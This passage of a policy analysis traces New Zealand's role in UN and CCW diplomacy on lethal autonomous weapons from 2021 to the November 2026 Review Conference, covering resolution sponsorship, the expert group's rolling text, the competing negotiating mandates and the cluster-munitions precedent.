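New Zealand spoke once, but the UN's page for the meeting doesn't include its statement, and what it said is unclear. Only three of the 21 governments that spoke for themselves in that exchange (Germany, Austria and Iran) have statements on the page, so the omission doesn't suggest that New Zealand took the meeting lightly. Duncan's remarks in Geneva the previous November are the nearest guide to New Zealand's view of the talks, but they don't show what a different speaker said six months later.

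New Zealand was more active in the consultations than some of the states that had tabled the resolution, but it was not among the most active governments. It did not organise any of the side events listed on the UN's page. Austria held one on human rights with Stop Killer Robots, and Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Costa Rica hosted a reception. Among the states that had tabled the resolution, Austria spoke in seven sessions, Costa Rica, Ireland and Mexico in five each, and Kiribati in three. Belgium, like New Zealand, spoke once. Liechtenstein, Malta, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago are not on the list of speakers.

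New Zealand's absence from the Australian statement is more interesting, because it left the country as the only Five Eyes member not on record against a second track. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom had all signed the statement, and the United States raised its own objection. Declining to sign is a small act, and New Zealand could hardly have signed a warning about the New York talks when it had just helped to create them. Still, it was willing to differ publicly from Australia and Canada, although it usually stays close to them on disarmament and the three regularly make joint statements in the First Committee.

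### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

After the talks, Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and to prepare a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. Amnesty International had asked for much the same during the meeting.

The next draft was more modest. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the Assembly called on the weapons convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This went somewhat further than resolution 79/62, which had only noted that the Secretary-General wanted negotiations. The Assembly now mentioned them as its own aim, though it was addressing a body that works by consensus.

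New Zealand again sponsored the original draft, A/C.1/80/L.41, dated 14 October 2025. The number of initial sponsors rose to 21, and another ten joined later. All 16 from the year before returned, though Trinidad and Tobago joined only later. Tonga and Vanuatu were new, bringing the number of Pacific sponsors to four, with New Zealand and Kiribati. Norway and Croatia dropped out, and Belgium was again the only NATO member.

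De Boer again spoke for New Zealand in the First Committee and repeated that it was "a main sponsor". Her reason for supporting the resolution had changed along with its text. In 2024 she had stressed that all UN members should consider the issue, whereas the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025) praises the resolution for highlighting the Geneva group's work and supporting its progress. She also called for "effective multilateral rules and limits" on autonomous weapons, which she had not done the year before. The phrase does not specify whether the rules should be binding, although New Zealand's policy does.

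The committee approved the draft on 6 November by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly. The number of votes in favour had barely changed since 2024, but twice as many states voted against and fewer than half as many abstained.

In October 2026 the committee approved draft L.37, the third text in this series since the Secretary-General's report, which called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour; five states voted against and nine abstained. The draft came closer than any other Assembly text on the subject to what New Zealand has wanted since 2021. New Zealand had sponsored each of the earlier resolutions and had more reason to sponsor this one, but it is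 unclear whether it did. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in early December. By then the parties to the weapons convention had already held their Review Conference in Geneva.

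## New Zealand in the Geneva expert group and at the 2026 Review Conference

The Review Conference had to decide what to do with three years of work by the Geneva expert group. New Zealand played a consistent but fairly small part in that work until the last few months, when it joined six other governments in asking for treaty negotiations.

### From the 2022 working paper to the statements of 2024

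New Zealand had no settled position to argue in Geneva until the Cabinet decision of 2021. The next year it signed a working paper on the group's future, in which Argentina and 22 other states (2022) asked the group to acknowledge "the centrality of the human element in the use of force". The coalition that New Zealand later worked with in New York had largely formed in Geneva. Thirteen of the 23 states that signed the paper went on to table resolution 79/62, and six of the seven that proposed negotiations in 2026 were also among the 23.

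At the group's first session of 2024, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade asked for a "new, specific prohibition" on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, "including those with effects that cannot be anticipated or controlled". A ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully adds little to existing law, as opponents of a treaty often point out, but explicitly including weapons with unpredictable effects gives governments something to check before they field a weapon. New Zealand wanted regulations or positive obligations for autonomous weapons outside the ban.

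It also asked for a "flexible and technology-agnostic" definition, because a narrow one might exclude later inventions. If a treaty covered only weapons that use machine learning, for example, a manufacturer could avoid it by using another technique.

Jikita de Schot, a policy officer at the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, repeated these requests at the second session that year. She urged delegations to use the chair's new "rolling text" to make concrete progress, and reminded them that they were meant to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

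### The rolling text

The rolling text was a draft of the elements that in den Bosch compiled from governments' proposals and revised as the talks went on. Agreement on any paragraph was provisional, and the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". That version described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and "technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target. The wording does not depend on any particular technique. New Zealand had asked for that kind of definition, though many other governments wanted the same thing.

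Some changes went the other way. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, vol. 14, no. 1* records that participants in consultations in early 2026 complained that the draft no longer included language on predictability, traceability and reliability. New Zealand's proposed ban depends on predictability, but it is unclear whether New Zealand was among those who complained.

In den Bosch planned to skip the general debate at the March 2026 session and take comments on each part of the text, which suited delegations with detailed drafting proposals. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that spoke at least five times that week and named 25 of them, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. New Zealand is not among the 25, so it was probably one of the quieter delegations. Its position on the text is clearest from what it signed.

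### The joint statement and its numbers

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 39 parties to the convention, including New Zealand, and three observer states. Its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) describes the rolling text as unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations". These states approved of the text's two tiers of prohibitions and restrictions, and thought that states could settle any outstanding issues during the negotiations.

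New Zealand was the only Five Eyes member to sign the statement. France and Germany also signed. In May they had joined Australia in opposing a second track in New York, but the statement called for negotiations within the weapons convention. It called for "an instrument" without saying that it should be legally binding. New Zealand wanted a binding one, but the other signatories did not necessarily want the same.

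The statement became a working paper for the parties' annual meeting that November. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted it on behalf of 44 states, made up of 42 parties and two observers. Campaigners give a total of 46 because they count every state that signed either document. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined since September, while Malawi and Samoa had signed the statement but are not listed in the paper.

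The paper received almost no attention at the annual meeting. States had struggled to find a country willing to chair the meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), and dropped the usual three-day agenda. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, vol. 13, no. 5* says the meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate. The published paper is dated two weeks after the meeting.

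### What the group agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in a session that ran from Friday 4 September 2026 into the early hours of Saturday. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the agreed elements cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. They do not cover cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and timing.

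New Zealand had argued against making lethality part of the subject and lost that point. The exclusion also leaves open whether the elements apply when a person takes only a few seconds to approve a machine's choice of target. A government could argue that they do not, because the person decided on the target and the timing.

The group listed ways to comply with the law of war: responsible human command and control, suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and the ability to deactivate a weapon where feasible. The limits on time and area are more specific than anything in New Zealand's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. The group also wanted safeguards against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much, and agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

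Governments gave up a good deal to get this far. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted that the text lacked practical guidance on human judgement and control and did not address ethics. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, attributes much of the weakening to the United States and Russia, and quotes a person familiar with the talks, who told the Washington Post, "It was death by a thousand paper cuts."

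The most important omission for New Zealand was the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC noted in a working paper, according to 日本時事新聞, that this ban had broad support but did not reach the final text. The ICRC also thought the group had only reaffirmed general principles of the law of war, without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. France viewed the report much more favourably and told the preparatory meeting that it contained "clear prohibitions". Both descriptions could be accurate if the prohibitions mostly restate existing law, but New Zealand had asked for something new and specific. The report did keep a weaker provision on predictability. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

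New Zealand spoke on the first day of that meeting. An automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), records it as saying it was "high time" to move from deliberation to negotiating "an effective, binding regulatory framework". It wanted "specific rules on autonomous weapons systems" because, it said, their characteristics make it harder to uphold the law of war. It called the agreed elements foundations to build on and, unlike Austria and Panama, did not complain in this statement about what the group had cut.

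### Competing mandates

In October New Zealand joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in formally proposing that the expert group negotiate a new protocol in three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting. The seven states did not propose any particular prohibitions, so the plan left open whether the ban on unpredictable weapons would return. In a later working paper, they argued that negotiators should deal with the remaining disagreements as they went along, since another round of discussion would only repeat the last one.

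Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the conference committee on new weapons, proposed a slower version on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer's plan would also lead to a draft protocol, but a year later and with five more days of negotiation in total. The United States proposed a non-binding document on 4 November, and the conference's decision borrowed from both plans.

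| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand and six others | Draft protocol | 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted in November | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

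### The objections

At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that Russia did not see "any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript of the second day. In Russia's view, the law of war already applies in full and autonomous weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce harm. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted states to decide for themselves what form that control takes. It also wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions".

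The United States made a more practical case in its November paper. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, it argued that states can revise a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. The point about revision is a good one, because a treaty written around the machines of 2027 could become outdated, but the point applies mainly to technical detail. A treaty could contain a few lasting prohibitions and leave testing standards to guidelines, and Switzerland had already said it was open to combining binding and non-binding elements in this way.

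India wanted enough time for further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the UK, France and Germany as resisting a binding law. France and Germany had signed the 2025 joint statement, and France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Perhaps they wanted to negotiate an instrument without committing to a binding one. The wording that New Zealand signed in 2025 had allowed for this.

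### The decision of 21 November

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiations. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). It is unclear what New Zealand said from the floor that week. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government was also one of the seven, told the Associated Press that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

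Bot Mutiny relays the Guardian's account of diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate filibustering and thought the Americans were looking for an agreement. This account is second-hand and comes from unnamed people on one side of the dispute, but the conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. The final document does not name the states that objected, but in September Russia had accepted the rules for the preparatory meeting only on condition that non-governmental organisations kept to their specialist subjects and did not accuse states.

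Under the new mandate, the expert group will draft an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The previous mandate covered only elements of such an instrument. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development and, in its 2028 report, recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session under the new mandate is due to begin on 1 March 2027.

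This is some progress, and the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward", but the conference postponed the question of legal force. The group has to adopt its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can prevent it from recommending a protocol in 2028, just as they could keep the word "negotiate" out in 2026.

New Zealand could also have blocked the mandate. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources", and Panama had suggested cutting the group to five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself. None of the seven blocked it. The old mandate was expiring, so a refusal would have left the convention with no group on autonomous weapons, and many of the governments that New Zealand hopes to bring into a treaty would have blamed those who refused. The drawback of accepting is that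 cautious governments can now say they should wait for the 2028 report before trying anything else.

### The cluster-munitions precedent

New Zealand had been in a similar position 20 years earlier. At the convention's 2006 Review Conference it joined Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico and Sweden in proposing a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The parties agreed only to further talks. Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, beginning in Oslo in February 2007. New Zealand hosted one of the main preparatory conferences, in Wellington, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Talks within the weapons convention continued until 2011 but produced no protocol.

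Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster-munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster-munitions negotiations took about that long, from Oslo to Dublin. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were among the proposers in both 2006 and 2026, so several governments in the present group have seen that negotiating outside the convention can work.

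The precedent also shows that they would give up the participation of major military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster-munitions treaty, and Russia has used the weapons widely in Ukraine. Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban in this way because the negotiators of 2008 could identify a cluster bomb by how it was built, while New Zealand's test depends partly on software and on where people use the weapon. New Zealand also wants to regulate some autonomous weapons and keep using them, so states would have to agree on detailed standards as well as a ban. Those standards would be more useful if the states with the most advanced weapons helped to write them.

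Even members of the convention would not be bound by a new protocol unless they joined it. By May 2026, only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. Russia and the United States could let other states adopt a protocol without joining it themselves. They may oppose one anyway because other countries, including their allies, would judge them by the standard it set.

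### Article 8 and the other routes

A majority of the parties can request a negotiating conference under Article 8, which would be a middle option between the expert group and a separate treaty. Panama mentioned this option twice in September 2026, citing a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. Egypt, which reportedly shouted at the chair in November over the exclusion of non-members, could take part because non-members may attend.

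The 70 parties that had supported negotiating on the basis of the expert group's text would be enough to call one. But they endorsed drafts that predate the September 2026 cuts, and Automated Decision Research notes that some of the states it counted had not explicitly supported a legal instrument. Some parties may also prefer to wait while the expert group is still working.

Article 8 might not remove the veto either. Any new protocol has to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore bring Russia and the United States to a negotiation that either might still be able to block at the end. The other governments could try to agree on different voting rules, but they would probably spend the first days of the conference arguing about them.

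The General Assembly could avoid that problem by starting negotiations under its own rules, or a group of willing states could start them without anyone else's approval, as Norway did. Either group could return to the stronger draft under discussion at the end of August 2026 and restore the ban on unpredictable weapons. New Zealand's 2021 policy allows it to work in "any other credible fora", so it would not need a new Cabinet decision to take part.
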